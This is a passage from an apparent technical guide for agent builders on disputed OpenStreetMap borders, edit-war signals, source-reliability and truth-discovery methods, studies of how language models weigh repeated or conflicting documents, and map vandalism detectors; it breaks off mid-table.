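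On 14 November 2018 the group changed its position. The new resolution, in the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Working Group Minutes/DWG 2018-11-14 Crimea* (2018), put Crimea in Russia's relation only, for as long as Russia controlled it on the ground. Crimea's land boundaries would still be marked as disputed. The group took no position on whether Russia's control was legal.

In *The Ukrainian community declares disagreement with the DWG decision* (2018), the Ukrainian OpenStreetMap community called the decision a direct threat to Ukraine's sovereignty. It pointed out that the United Nations, the European Union and many others recognise Crimea as Ukrainian, and that OpenStreetMap treated similar territories, such as Transnistria and Abkhazia, differently. It also warned that international sanctions could put organisations using the map at risk.

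Kilkenni (2018), in *DWG authority on decisions over territorial disputes*, added that the Foundation's policy lists international recognition as well as physical control. Kilkenni argued that a national border is a political construct, which a mapper cannot observe like a tree or a building. Kilkenni also complained that the group had asked Ukrainian mappers for facts but never for their arguments, and that it had upset a fragile truce.

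Other mappers defended the decision in the comments on Kilkenni's post. One, imagico, replied that the group was only documenting a principle it already followed, and named Western Sahara, Taiwan, the Kuril Islands and the Falklands for comparison. Another, redsteakraw, argued that people who travel to a place or live there need to know who enforces the laws and collects the taxes, and that one exception would encourage demands for more.

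The map gives each side some support. It follows physical control in Kashmir and the Kuril Islands, but in 2023 it still showed Abkhazia and South Ossetia as part of Georgia. The OpenStreetMap Wiki distinguishes those two regions because Russia treats them as sovereign states and doesn't claim them as its own. In *Crimea situation*, Straupis (2020) objected more broadly that most borders in OpenStreetMap come from legal documents and other maps, so mappers had never really followed the rule. That fairly describes where the lines come from, but mappers can still check a line copied from a treaty against who controls the land.

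The ruling didn't end the dispute. On 30 November, andergrin (2018, *#CrimeaІsUkraine #DWG #CrimeaMap #КримЦеУкраїна #ИхТамНет*) announced that Ukrainian mappers were restoring Ukraine's internationally recognised border. On 10 December the Foundation's board reversed the ruling and brought back the 2014 arrangement (van Exel, 2018, *Board decision on Crimea complaint*). Eight weeks later, Koppenhoefer (2019), writing under the same title, criticised the board for not yet explaining why.

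The board eventually answered that it did not want to weaken the general rule and that the community as a whole found the 2014 exception much more acceptable. Koppenhoefer disagreed, arguing that the rule exists precisely for cases like Crimea and that any exception makes the project less neutral (message quoted in Samu, 2020, *Crimea situation*).

OpenStreetMap still shows Crimea as part of both Ukraine and Russia, so an agent that looks up the country of an address there will find two. Software that expects only one may return whichever it reads first. Elsewhere, the OpenStreetMap Foundation follows its policy that borders show which police and army are in charge. The Foundation's *Board/Minutes/2026-05* (2026) restate this policy and record complaints about boundaries in Cyprus, Georgia and Kuwait.

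### How disputed borders differ from other entries

In 2023, researchers published a global analysis of territorial disputes in OpenStreetMap's full edit history. Disputed features had more versions than ordinary boundaries, including more versions that diverged from each other, and more people had edited them. Their tags were also more complete, especially the names. Changesets related to disputes generally attracted more discussion and were concentrated where real territorial disputes exist.

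This complicates the quality measures described earlier. A disputed border would score well in "Is OSM up-to-date?" for its many versions and editors, even though some of those versions only undid other people's edits.

People who edit disputed features are generally more active than other mappers. They tend to have a special interest in boundaries, but most don't focus on disputed ones, and most of their edits have nothing to do with disputes. An agent that distrusted everyone who had taken part in a dispute would reject a lot of good mapping.

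The researchers conclude that it can be inaccurate to see the data either as converging on the truth or as a set of equal opinions. In Kashmir, for example, better surveying won't make India and Pakistan agree on a border, so waiting for a final version is pointless. But the rival lines don't have equal status, because OpenStreetMap gives the main place to the line of actual control.

### Tags that record who claims what

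A boundary in a map database can carry tags that describe a dispute over it. In 2019 the mapper nvk, the main author of the free map dataset Natural Earth, set out to add these tags around the world. nvk (2019) explains in *Disputed boundary tagging sprint (2019-03)* how they let one database produce several maps. The tag disputed_by lists the countries that reject a line, and claimed_by lists those that claim one. Software drawing India's view shows the lines India claims, hides the lines India disputes, and otherwise shows the boundaries as they are on the ground. Most of the line of control in Kashmir is tagged disputed_by=IN;PK, so that part is hidden in both the Indian and the Pakistani view.

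Another tag, recognized_by, lists countries that make no claim of their own but accept somebody else's. Algeria, for example, recognises Western Sahara's claim (nvk, 2019, *August 2019 disputed boundaries update*).

For Ecuador's sea boundary, the line that follows the country's own claim is tagged claimed_by=EC and disputed_by=ES;SE;US (Spain, Sweden and the United States). The database also contains an alternative line with the two lists swapped. An agent can therefore tell that the boundary is disputed, by whom, and where each side would put it.

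If a source stores only one of the lines, its users lose all three. The Foundation's policy invites map-makers to substitute other borders for the main set, but they need to know that there is a choice and find the other line. The mailing-list message *OSMF silently sides with Russia?* objected that the 2018 ruling would make it impossible to draw a correct political map from OpenStreetMap data. This was an exaggeration, since Crimea's own boundaries would have stayed in the database. A program could have added the area back to Ukraine, but only someone who already knew about the dispute would have written it.

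Some mappers opposed claim tags because nobody can verify a claim by visiting the place. In the comments on nvk's first post, woodpeck, a member of the Data Working Group writing in a personal capacity, warned that OpenStreetMap's usual practice would support anyone who deleted a claim for lack of evidence. As a possible compromise, woodpeck suggested keeping the claims in a separate database. Another mapper, nyuriks, replied that two databases would need twice the tools and upkeep.

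Coverage was also incomplete. By August 2019 nvk had finished 17 disputes and listed 52 as not completed, including the West Bank, the Golan Heights and Northern Cyprus. A missing tag is therefore weak evidence that a border is undisputed.

The tags can also be wrong. In Kashmir, somebody had typed CH, the code for Switzerland, instead of CN for China, so the tags recorded a border dispute between India and Switzerland. In April 2026 a mapper who had read nvk's post tagged a disputed sea area between Colombia and Venezuela. Another mapper pointed out that the tagging implied a third country there.

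Many map images omit the tags that mark a border as disputed. Only one of the featured map layers on OpenStreetMap's website draws disputed international borders with dashed lines, so an agent that reads an image from another layer may mistake a disputed border for an ordinary one.

### Signals to compute from an edit history

Claim tags cover boundaries, so they don't help with a disagreement about vans on Mill Bridge. For that, the builder needs the entry's history.

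The builder takes one fact, such as the access tag, and lists every value it has had, with the editor and the time. A missing tag counts as a value, because half of this edit war consists of removing the tag. Comparing whole versions, as Sumi and colleagues did, would miss a revert that also corrected the road surface.

A program can use this list to count how often the fact returned to an earlier value and how many pairs of editors have reverted each other's changes. It should also record the date of the latest mutual revert, because even a single pair is worth reporting if they reverted each other last week.

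Some of these reversals will reflect real changes on the ground. If Mill Bridge closes every winter, and Ann records the closures while Ben records the reopenings, the program will find a mutual revert even though the two agree. The dates and changeset comments usually make this clear. Automatic editing programs can also revert each other, and organised vandalism, such as the 2023 attacks on the map of Israel, can produce many reverts. Later sections cover both.

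An edit war can also span several objects. The OpenStreetMap Wiki lists repeated deletion and recreation of a feature as one sign of a dispute. Each new copy of Mill Bridge has its own ID number and a short history that shows no conflict, so the program should also look for deleted objects at the same location.

The program can also collect evidence of a dispute from outside the sequence of values, including changeset discussions, notes like the one in Jerusalem, claim tags, and places that lie inside two countries at once.

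Road tags have no established threshold, but the builder can set one the way the Wikipedia researchers checked M. The builder would read the histories of about 30 entries with no mutual reverts, 30 with one pair and 30 with several, and count the real disputes in each group. When an entry is contested, the agent should receive both values and the date of the latest revert, not just a warning. The next section covers how to choose between the values.

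### When only the latest snapshot is available

If a source publishes only its current version, the builder can save a copy every week and look for values that return after being replaced. This can easily miss a dispute. Suppose each side's value is in place half the time and the weekly copies are independent. The chance that four copies all show the same value is 2 × 0.5⁴, or 12.5%. If one side reverts so quickly that its value is in place 90% of the time, the chance is 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴, or about 66%. More frequent copies help, but if they don't show who made each change, the builder can't tell a mutual revert from repaired vandalism.

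On the first day, the builder has only the snapshot. Claim tags, explanatory notes, overlapping countries and blank names can still reveal a dispute. A high version number on a simple object can also reveal one, if the extract includes version numbers, but it may only mean that mappers maintained the object carefully. If the program finds none of these signs, it should label the entry "unknown" rather than "uncontested".

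### Why a quiet entry may be neglected

Even a complete edit history with no reverts doesn't prove that people agree on an entry. In Weigell's study, most entries for Bavarian wayside crosses had no reverts, but perhaps nobody had looked at them again.

People may also have stopped editing on purpose. In April 2022 the Ukrainian OpenStreetMap community asked everyone not to map Ukraine during the war. A lack of edits there after that could mean that mappers respected the appeal, so it would be a serious mistake to read it as agreement about the border or as evidence that the roads were unchanged.

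An entry counts as agreed only if someone who could have objected has looked at it. A survey date from a second mapper is good evidence of this if the survey covered the fact in question. Later edits to other tags on Mill Bridge are weaker evidence, because those mappers may never have noticed the access tag. If the entry has only one editor and no survey date, its age is not evidence of agreement.

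When only one department can edit a company folder, a dispute about an entry may leave no trace in the folder. A driver who knows that the notice about Mill Bridge is wrong can't change it, so the agent's builder has to look for the disagreement in complaints, phone calls and delivery logs.

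## Weighing sources that disagree

Suppose the council's website lists Mill Bridge as closed and three travel websites list it as open. An edit history can reveal a dispute within one source, but the delivery agent needs a way to choose among four separate sources.

*Data Fusion*, a set of tutorial slides by Dong and Naumann (2009), lists the simple rules that database builders use. Software can take the majority's value, the most recent value or the value from a chosen source, or it can pass the conflict to a person. The slides match rules to kinds of fact, for example taking the most recent value for an address and the motor vehicle department's value for a date of birth.

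### Where simple rules fail

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives a small example in which the majority is usually wrong. Five sources list the employers of five computer scientists, and only source 1 is right about all five.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
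| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gives the wrong employer for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy because sources 4 and 5 copied their data from source 3. The same thing happens with news. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines that both spread across many sites.

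An agent checking whether a bridge is open will be misled by the newest source if a travel website copied last year's list of open bridges after the council posted its closure notice. The most official source will be out of date until Monday if a flood closes the bridge on Saturday and the council doesn't update its website over the weekend. The agent could instead trust a first-hand observer, such as a driver who crossed this morning, but the driver can't see a crack that an engineer found inside a support and may not know about a closure order that starts at noon.

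### Adding up the evidence

A better approach is to weight each source according to how often it is right. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If there are two possible answers and the sources err independently, a source that is right with probability p adds ln(p/(1 − p)) to the log-odds of its answer.

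Suppose the council's website is right 80% of the time and each travel website 60% of the time. The council's website adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favour of "closed". Each travel website adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of "open", and the three together add 1.22. The probability that the bridge is closed is therefore 54%. If all three travel websites copied one original, they add only 0.41 together, and the probability rises to 73%.

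This assumes that "open" and "closed" were equally likely before the agent looked at any source. If 95% of bridges are open on a typical day, "open" starts with an advantage of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. That is larger than the council's 1.39, so an agent using these numbers would ignore almost every closure.

The mistake is to use one accuracy figure for two different errors. Councils often fail to list a closure but rarely list an open bridge as closed. Suppose the council lists 70% of closed bridges as closed, and 1% of open ones. A "closed" listing then adds ln(0.70/0.01) = 4.25 to the log-odds of closure, which outweighs the 2.94 against it and makes closure 79% likely. An "open" listing subtracts only ln(0.99/0.30) = 1.19.

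### Estimating reliability and truth together

A builder can measure these error rates by checking whether a sample of each source's entries is true. When that is impossible, truth discovery methods estimate them from the pattern of agreement between sources. These methods treat a source as reliable if its claims are mostly true, and a claim as probably true if reliable sources make it, which is circular but workable. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, an early example, estimates each source's error rate separately for each true answer.

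This simpler example uses Dong and colleagues' formulas for sources that don't copy each other. A bus company, the council and a travel forum between them list the status of five bridges. All three agree on two bridges, and the forum disagrees with the other sources on another two. The council lists the fifth, Mill Bridge, as closed, the forum lists it as open, and the bus company has no entry for it.

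1. Give every source the same accuracy, say 80%, and so the same weight of 1.39.
2. For each bridge, add up the weights on each side and convert the difference to a probability. The answer is 98% likely where all three agree and 80% likely where two outvote the forum. Mill Bridge is a tie, at 50%.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its own entries. This gives 89% for the bus company, 81% for the council and 57% for the forum.
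4. Repeat step 2 with the new accuracies. The council's weight is now 1.48 and the forum's is 0.30, so Mill Bridge is closed with a probability of 76%.

The other four bridges have broken the tie over Mill Bridge, although they have nothing to do with it. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 until the accuracies settle, but one more round raises the probability to 94%, which is far more certainty than data on five bridges can justify. The method needs many facts per source.

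TruthFinder, an earlier method by Yin and colleagues, runs a similar loop but treats a claim as true if at least one of its sources is right, and ignores the sources that disagree. This makes its confidence scores too high, so it includes a factor that reduces them all. For the five computer scientists, it still labels everything in source 3 as true.

Both methods can fail badly when the majority is wrong. If the bus company and the council took their lists from the same outdated survey, the forum may be the only correct source, but the loop will give it the lowest accuracy score.

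### Finding out who copied whom

If two sources share an unusual error, one has probably copied the other or both have copied a third, whereas two sources that agree on the truth may both just be accurate. Dong and colleagues turn this inference into a calculation. In their main test, they assumed that a source working independently is wrong 20% of the time, that each fact has 100 possible wrong values, and that a copier copies 80% of its entries.

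If each source is wrong 20% of the time, with 100 equally likely wrong values, two independent sources give the same wrong value with probability 0.2²/100, or 0.0004. If one source instead copies 80% of its values from the other, the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.0004, or about 0.16. Each shared error therefore multiplies the odds that one source copied the other by about 400. Each shared correct value multiplies those odds by only 1.2, and each difference divides them by five.

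When a field has only two possible values, such as open and closed, two lists are much more likely to share an error by chance, so a shared error multiplies the odds of a common origin by only 4.2. A builder who suspects that two bridge lists have a common origin should therefore look for shared errors in fields with many possible values, such as a misspelled street name or a wrong telephone number.

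The software then reduces the weight of probable copiers. It counts the first source in full, then multiplies each later source's weight by (1 − 0.8 × the probability of copying) once for each source already counted. If there is a 40% chance that one travel website in any pair copied the other, the three websites count as 1 + 0.68 + 0.46, or 2.14 sources. Together they add 0.87 in favour of "open" on Mill Bridge, compared with 0.41 if they were pure copies and 1.22 if they were independent.

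Recognising a shared error requires knowing the true value, which is what the software is meant to find. It therefore estimates the copying between sources, the accuracy of each source and the true values in turn, over repeated rounds. In the example with five computer scientists, it identified the right employer for all five by the fourth round.

The main test used 24,364 listings of book authors from 877 online bookshops. Dong and colleagues checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

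| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| TruthFinder | 83% |
| Accuracy only | 79% |
| Copying only | 83% |
| Accuracy and copying | 87% |
| Accuracy, copying and similar spellings | 89% |

Size and popularity were poor guides to quality. A vote limited to the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right for 58% of the books. In simulations where most sources were copiers, methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a plain vote, because the copies made the source they copied look reliable.

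These methods compare values in tables. Software has to extract the claims from documents before it can compare them, and copied text may be easier to detect than copied errors. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, looked for near-identical text in 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since many of the matching articles were outside the sample. Their program recognised 92% of articles that had been trimmed the way newspapers trim agency stories, but none that a language model had reworded.

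### How language models combine conflicting documents

Most agents use none of these calculations. They put the retrieved documents into a prompt and leave the weighing to the language model. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, tested this with 500 questions and an average of 5.5 documents per question. Some questions had several right answers because a name was ambiguous. When the question was Michael Jordan's year of birth, for example, the documents gave 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. The researchers also added irrelevant documents and documents in which they had replaced the right answer with a wrong one, such as 1998. A response counted as correct only if it gave every valid answer and no false one.

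With all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B got 32.6% right, GPT-4o-mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B 20.6%. MADAM-RAG, the researchers' method, gives each document to a separate copy of the model. Another call to the model summarises the answers, and the copies may revise theirs for up to three rounds. This prevents three documents about the basketball player from outweighing the one about the professor. MADAM-RAG raised the scores modestly, to 34.4%, 28.0% and 26.4%, and used up to about 20 model calls per question.

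A later test suggests that the gain may not extend to more natural text. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapted the method to conflicts between Chinese and English documents. It beat a single prompt when the documents followed templates, but did worse than a single prompt when they read more naturally.

### Repetition can look like confirmation

Metales and colleagues asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models could rely only on the reports. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

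| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they have one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models treated reprints as confirmation and largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note and accepted none of the claims, even though the wire story is still one report and the model had accepted 64% of the claims from a single report. All four models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones.

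When sources disagree, repeated text may influence a model more than the number of people behind a claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, places and products. When a government agency contradicted a single social media user, the models favoured the agency. When the user's table appeared twice, all 13 favoured the user. When the table appeared once with two different users named above it, they still favoured the agency, although two users are better evidence than one user repeated. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference.

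*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found a similar effect with real web pages on controversial yes-or-no questions. The study gave four models up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answer. Different documents changed the answer in 63–68% of cases, and paraphrases of a single document did so in 70–77%. For Llama 3.1 70B, different documents were more effective when there were only one or two, but paraphrases were more effective in larger numbers. Repetition had less effect on that model when the prompt already contained a document on each side, so retrieving opposing evidence may give some protection.

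The strongest models can do much better if they know how the reports are related. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources, each report right 65% of the time, and told them how strongly the errors within a source were correlated. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 if they are copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted them almost exactly right. At correlations of 0.3 and 0.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.64 and 2.18 reports, and GPT-6 Luna counted them as only 0.67 and 0.78.

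Telling Opus 5.5 and Sol to use only one report per source made them less accurate whenever the reports were not pure copies, because both models followed the instruction and discarded useful evidence. The same instruction helped Haiku when the reports were copies. Builders should therefore test such an instruction on the model their agent uses. Real documents almost never state how their errors are correlated, so finding out where each document got its information is still the harder task.

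Software can group near-identical documents before the reader sees them and show one from each group, with a note of how many the group contains. Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting false claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles. Grouping reduced the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from at least 57% to 9%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 points.

### Official names, positions, dates and statistics

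When claims were not repeated, the models tested by Schuster and colleagues mostly favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. This is often a sensible default, but Schuster and colleagues stress that no ranking of sources is right in every context. Institutions can be subject to lobbying, and people affected by a problem sometimes know more about it than the authorities, as villagers might about a collapsed bridge.

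The order of the documents also affects the answer, but the direction varies. In Naphade's test, Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer if the document supporting it came first. In StaleBench, Qwen2.5 14B mostly gave whichever value came last. A builder can check for this by asking the same question with the documents in reverse order and seeing whether the answer changes.

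A recent date can raise a passage's ranking even when the date is invented. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and Chen (2025) added made-up publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank the passages by relevance. Passages with recent dates rose by as many as 95 places. The effect was smallest in the largest models, but all seven showed it. The tests used GPT-4o and older or similar models, and the newest models may well do better, as they did with misleading download dates.

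Precise statistics can give a source more influence than it deserves. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates. In one case, most of the group put customer retention at about 82%, while an analyst put it at 49% with a confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. The analyst's statistics were impossible, because a sample of 2,400 customers would give an interval of about two points either side.

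When a lone analyst contradicted the group using impossible statistics, Claude Opus 4.5 moved its estimate an average of 67% of the way from the group's figure to the analyst's, compared with 68% when the statistics were valid. Yet Opus found the flaw every time it was asked to review the retention claim by itself. A checklist naming the exact errors to look for reduced the two figures to 28% and 50%, so Opus became somewhat more selective but also gave less weight to sound evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 also became more selective, but gave somewhat less weight to valid statistics too. The checklist didn't noticeably reduce the influence of the impossible statistics on the other three models. Having the agent check each document separately before combining them may work better, though Pradhan and Goley didn't test this.

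Asking a model to explain its choice is not a reliable way to find these problems. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document had influenced its answer most, then removed the documents one at a time to check. The model named the right document for only 26% of the questions, while guessing would give about 11%, with about nine documents per question. An auditor should run the removal test rather than rely on the explanation.

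### One right answer, an ambiguous question or a real dispute

Weighing sources against each other helps only if they address the same question and it has one right answer. Suppose a dispatcher asks for the load limit on "Mill Bridge" and two documents give different figures. If both figures are for the same bridge and the same kind of limit, at least one is wrong, and the agent should weigh the documents and give one answer. But the county may have two bridges with that name, or one document may give the limit for the whole vehicle and the other the limit per axle. Both figures can then be correct, and the agent should give both and explain how they differ, or ask which one the dispatcher means.

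Until a court or the council decides whether the "private" sign has legal force, the agent should report both views, who holds them and why. One mapper considers the bridge closed to vans because of the sign, and another considers it open because they think the landowner had no right to put the sign up. If the agent reported only that sources disagree, the dispatcher wouldn't know whom to ask.

Asking what would end the disagreement helps tell these cases apart. If checking in person or consulting a record would settle it, the question has one right answer. If a more precise question would settle it, the original question was ambiguous. If people would still disagree after seeing all the same facts, the matter is disputed.

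Models have particular difficulty when sources express conflicting opinions. Cattan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions of this kind, and only 36.2% of its answers handled the conflict correctly. The faulty answers usually gave only one view or strongly favoured one. When the sources agreed, or one was simply out of date, the model often hedged unnecessarily. The choice of documents adds to the problem. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that a model that follows its documents faithfully will also tend to adopt their slant.

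Recognising a conflict doesn't guarantee a useful response. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conflicts that the available information could not settle. The models often described the conflict well but failed to ask the question whose answer would have changed their recommendation. Performance also varies greatly with the subject. In *KC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents facing conflicting information, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 80% of personal assistant tasks but 7% of tasks in a category called Region. Builders therefore can't assume that an agent that handles one kind of conflict well will handle another.

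### Does reporting both sides create false balance?

An agent that always reports both sides can make a fringe claim look as well supported as an established one. Search can easily create this false balance. Naphade's program searched for both answers to each question, for example "vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines do not cause autism". The resulting collection averages 4.5 passages for "yes" and 4.7 for "no" per question. This near-even split is a result of the search method and doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. Vaccines do not cause autism, and an agent that presented the matter as an open debate would mislead its user.

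An agent should report disagreement in proportion to the independent evidence, not the number of documents. Where the evidence strongly favours one answer, the agent should give that answer and mention the dissent only if the user needs to know about it. Saying who holds each view, and on what evidence, also helps the user see when one side is better supported. For example, "The council's engineer closed the bridge after an inspection, and an anonymous forum post says it is fine" reports both views without suggesting that they are equally credible.

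This doesn't fully answer the objection, because somebody still has to decide how good the evidence is. If the agent relies on agreement between sources, it will sometimes dismiss a lone source that is right, as with the forum and the outdated survey. Leaving the judgement to a model may not help much. In a small trial in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated the trustworthiness of documents before revising its answers, and this raised the score on a truthfulness test only from 85.03 to 85.19.

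Leaving out a view can also do more harm in a dispute than in a question of fact. The dispatcher loses nothing if the agent omits the forum post and the engineer is right. But if the agent omits one mapper's view of the "private" sign, it takes a side in a legal question it has no authority to settle, and the dispatcher may not learn of the disagreement until the landowner stops a van.

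## Screening edits for vandalism before using them

The delivery agent usually gets its roads from a single map. If a vandal deletes the closure tag on Mill Bridge at nine, the change goes live at once, and the agent may have no second source to check it against when it sends out a van at ten. The agent's builder therefore needs to screen new edits. A program can score each edit for signs of vandalism, or the agent can wait before using an edit, in case other mappers undo it.

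### Who vandalises maps, and why

*Defacing the map* (Ballatore, 2014) examines incidents that users reported on OpenStreetMap and WikiMapia, two maps that volunteers edit. It distinguishes six types of vandalism, and a single incident can belong to several of them.

| Type | Usual motive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Play | Boredom, or frustration with the editing software | Deleting a river |
| Ideological | Sending a political message | Giving the Assad family's home village in Syria an insulting name |
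| Fantasy | Humour or self-expression | West Harrisburg, an invented town in Illinois |
| Artistic | Self-expression | Pictures made from map shapes |
| Industrial | Indirect profit, for example by harming a competitor | Large-scale, automated damage to a rival's data |
| Spam | Direct profit | Tagging night clubs as tourist attractions |

Ballatore considered industrial vandalism the least likely type. In a suspected case from 2012, mappers traced false edits, including reversed one-way streets, to Google's computers. Google fired two contractors, and Ballatore found no evidence that the company had planned the edits. For a delivery agent, a reversed street is worse than an insulting name, because a name rarely changes the route.

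Some later cases don't fit neatly into one type. Pokémon Go players added false features that looked like fantasy vandalism, but their motive was to gain an advantage in the game. In 2018 a user gave places around New York City antisemitic names. Mappers quickly reverted the edits, but the names still reached apps that get map data from the company Mapbox, as Big Muddy Blog's *vandalism of openstreetmap* (2026) recounts.

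In South Korea, people damaged OpenStreetMap because they considered it dangerous. According to the forum discussion *Removing names from Military landuse areas*, a local news report on 10 October 2025 misrepresented OpenStreetMap as a security threat, and users then began deleting military sites, power plants and transmission stations. On 3 December, KennyDap (2025) wrote in *KennyDap's Diary* that the worst of the wave had begun about a week earlier, and that in that week KennyDap had rolled back hundreds of changes and, with the moderators' help, banned more than 50 accounts. Fitzpatrick (2025), writing for OpenStreetMap's Data Working Group, told one user that the group would treat such deletions as vandalism even if the reason was national security. The users may have believed they were protecting their country, but they knew they were removing things that exist.

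In August 2026, a user added nonexistent surveillance cameras to the map, arranged to spell offensive words. Ramm (2026) blocked the account for ten years, as *DeFlockerBlocker2026 blocked by woodpeck* records. That April, another user had added hundreds of implausible cameras in one small neighbourhood. Ramm (2026) had those removed too, but asked whether the user's app had malfunctioned and blocked the account for only a day. Both users added clusters of false cameras, and only the pattern the cameras formed suggested malice.

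Many edits that look like vandalism are mistakes. In early 2017, Neis checked roughly 1,200 suspicious changesets, mostly by new users, and commented on 283 of them (*Detecting vandalism in OpenStreetMap*, 2017). About 45% of those 283 were related to vandalism, or roughly one in ten of all the changesets checked. Only 20 of the comments got a reply from the editor, and some of those who replied hadn't realised they were changing the live map. The OpenStreetMap Wiki doesn't count simple mistakes as vandalism, but they can mislead an agent just as badly, so its builder will usually want to catch both.

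### Scoring edits with fixed rules

OSMPatrol, a program from 2012, downloads OpenStreetMap's latest changes every minute and scores each edit using handwritten rules. Part of the score is the user's reputation, which runs from 0 to 100%. Users can earn up to 20% for creating nodes, 20% for creating ways, 12% for creating relations, and 4% for using each of twelve common kinds of tag. The rest of the score depends on the edit itself. For a new object, the program checks whether its tags are in a list of 1,139 that the community recognises. For a changed object, it checks the previous editor's reputation, the date and number of the previous version, and whether the object has moved more than about 11 metres.

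In a one-week trial in August 2012, OSMPatrol flagged about 7 million of 16 million edits, or 44%. About half of the users it flagged had a reputation above 66%. Ballatore suggested that its rules were too broad.

OSMPatrol's developers then narrowed the results with three filters, which selected new or very low-reputation users, users who had changed or deleted more than 500 objects in an hour, and users who had moved a node by more than 500 metres. This still left several hundred users a day. Checking about a third of their edits revealed at least one real case of vandalism daily.

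Fixed rules are also easy to avoid. Someone who wants to move a shop 15 metres can move it one metre at a time, and none of the 15 edits will exceed the limit.

### Learning from invented vandalism

OSMWatchman, from 2020, learns its rules from examples using a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to an object, such as whether its outline is very long or its creator is new. The trees are trained on different random parts of the data, and the forest combines their predictions.

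OSMWatchman only checks buildings, so it couldn't protect Mill Bridge. It uses a building's shape, tags and edit history, the mapper's record, and whether the building overlaps water or woodland. Its developers had no collection of real map vandalism, so they drew fake buildings and altered real ones in four towns in France and Germany. They also invented the vandals' editing records.

After training on data from Aubervilliers, a suburb of Paris, OSMWatchman found all the fake vandalism there, but only 18% in Stuhr, a German town, and none in two more rural places. Training on both Aubervilliers and Stuhr made no difference in the rural places. Building shapes, data sources and the number of active mappers vary from place to place, so what the program had learned in one town didn't apply in another. Even in Pantin, next to Aubervilliers, it flagged genuine buildings because their tags contained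 web addresses, which are full of punctuation. A builder should therefore test any detector in the area where the agent works.

### How Ovid judges a changeset

Ovid, which Tempelmeier and Demidova (2022), in *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap*, describe in full, learns from real vandalism and covers every kind of map object. It judges a whole changeset using three groups of features:

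- **Changeset:** how many objects the user created, changed and deleted, how large an area the edits cover, which editing software the user chose, and how long the comment is.
- **User:** the age of the account, the number of weeks in which it was active, and its past edits.
- **Edits:** the type of each object, its version number, how many people had edited it before, how long ago the last edit was, and which tags or names changed.

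A vandal can hide one harmful edit among many harmless ones. Ovid deals with this through attention, a calculation that decides how much weight each edit gets. Ovid turns the user and changeset features into a list of numbers, Q, and each edit into another list. The lists for the edits form the rows of a table, K. Slightly simplified, the calculation is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) K,

where d is the length of each list. QKᵀ gives the dot product of Q with each edit, which is the edit's score. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming too large. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their total, so that the weights add up to 1. Multiplying by K then gives a weighted average of the edits.

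Suppose a new user adds two benches and deletes the closure tag on Mill Bridge, and these edits score 0, 0 and 2. Their weights are then about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, so the deletion makes up most of the average, whereas it would count for only a third of a plain average.

Ovid does this several times in parallel, with a different learned emphasis each time. It combines the results with the user and changeset features to produce a score between 0 and 1, and flags the changeset if the score is above 0.5. If a changeset has more edits than a set maximum, Ovid ignores the individual edits and uses only the other features. Tempelmeier and Demidova tried maximums of 10, 20 and 30.

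The main data set contained 18,276 changesets, half of them vandalism, and no user appeared in both the training and the test data. A second test used about 1,000 incidents that mappers had identified by hand in 2018 and a similar number of ordinary changesets. Precision is the percentage of flagged changesets that are vandalism, and recall is the percentage of vandalism that the program flags.

| Program | Precision, main test | Recall, main test | Precision, second test | Recall, second test |
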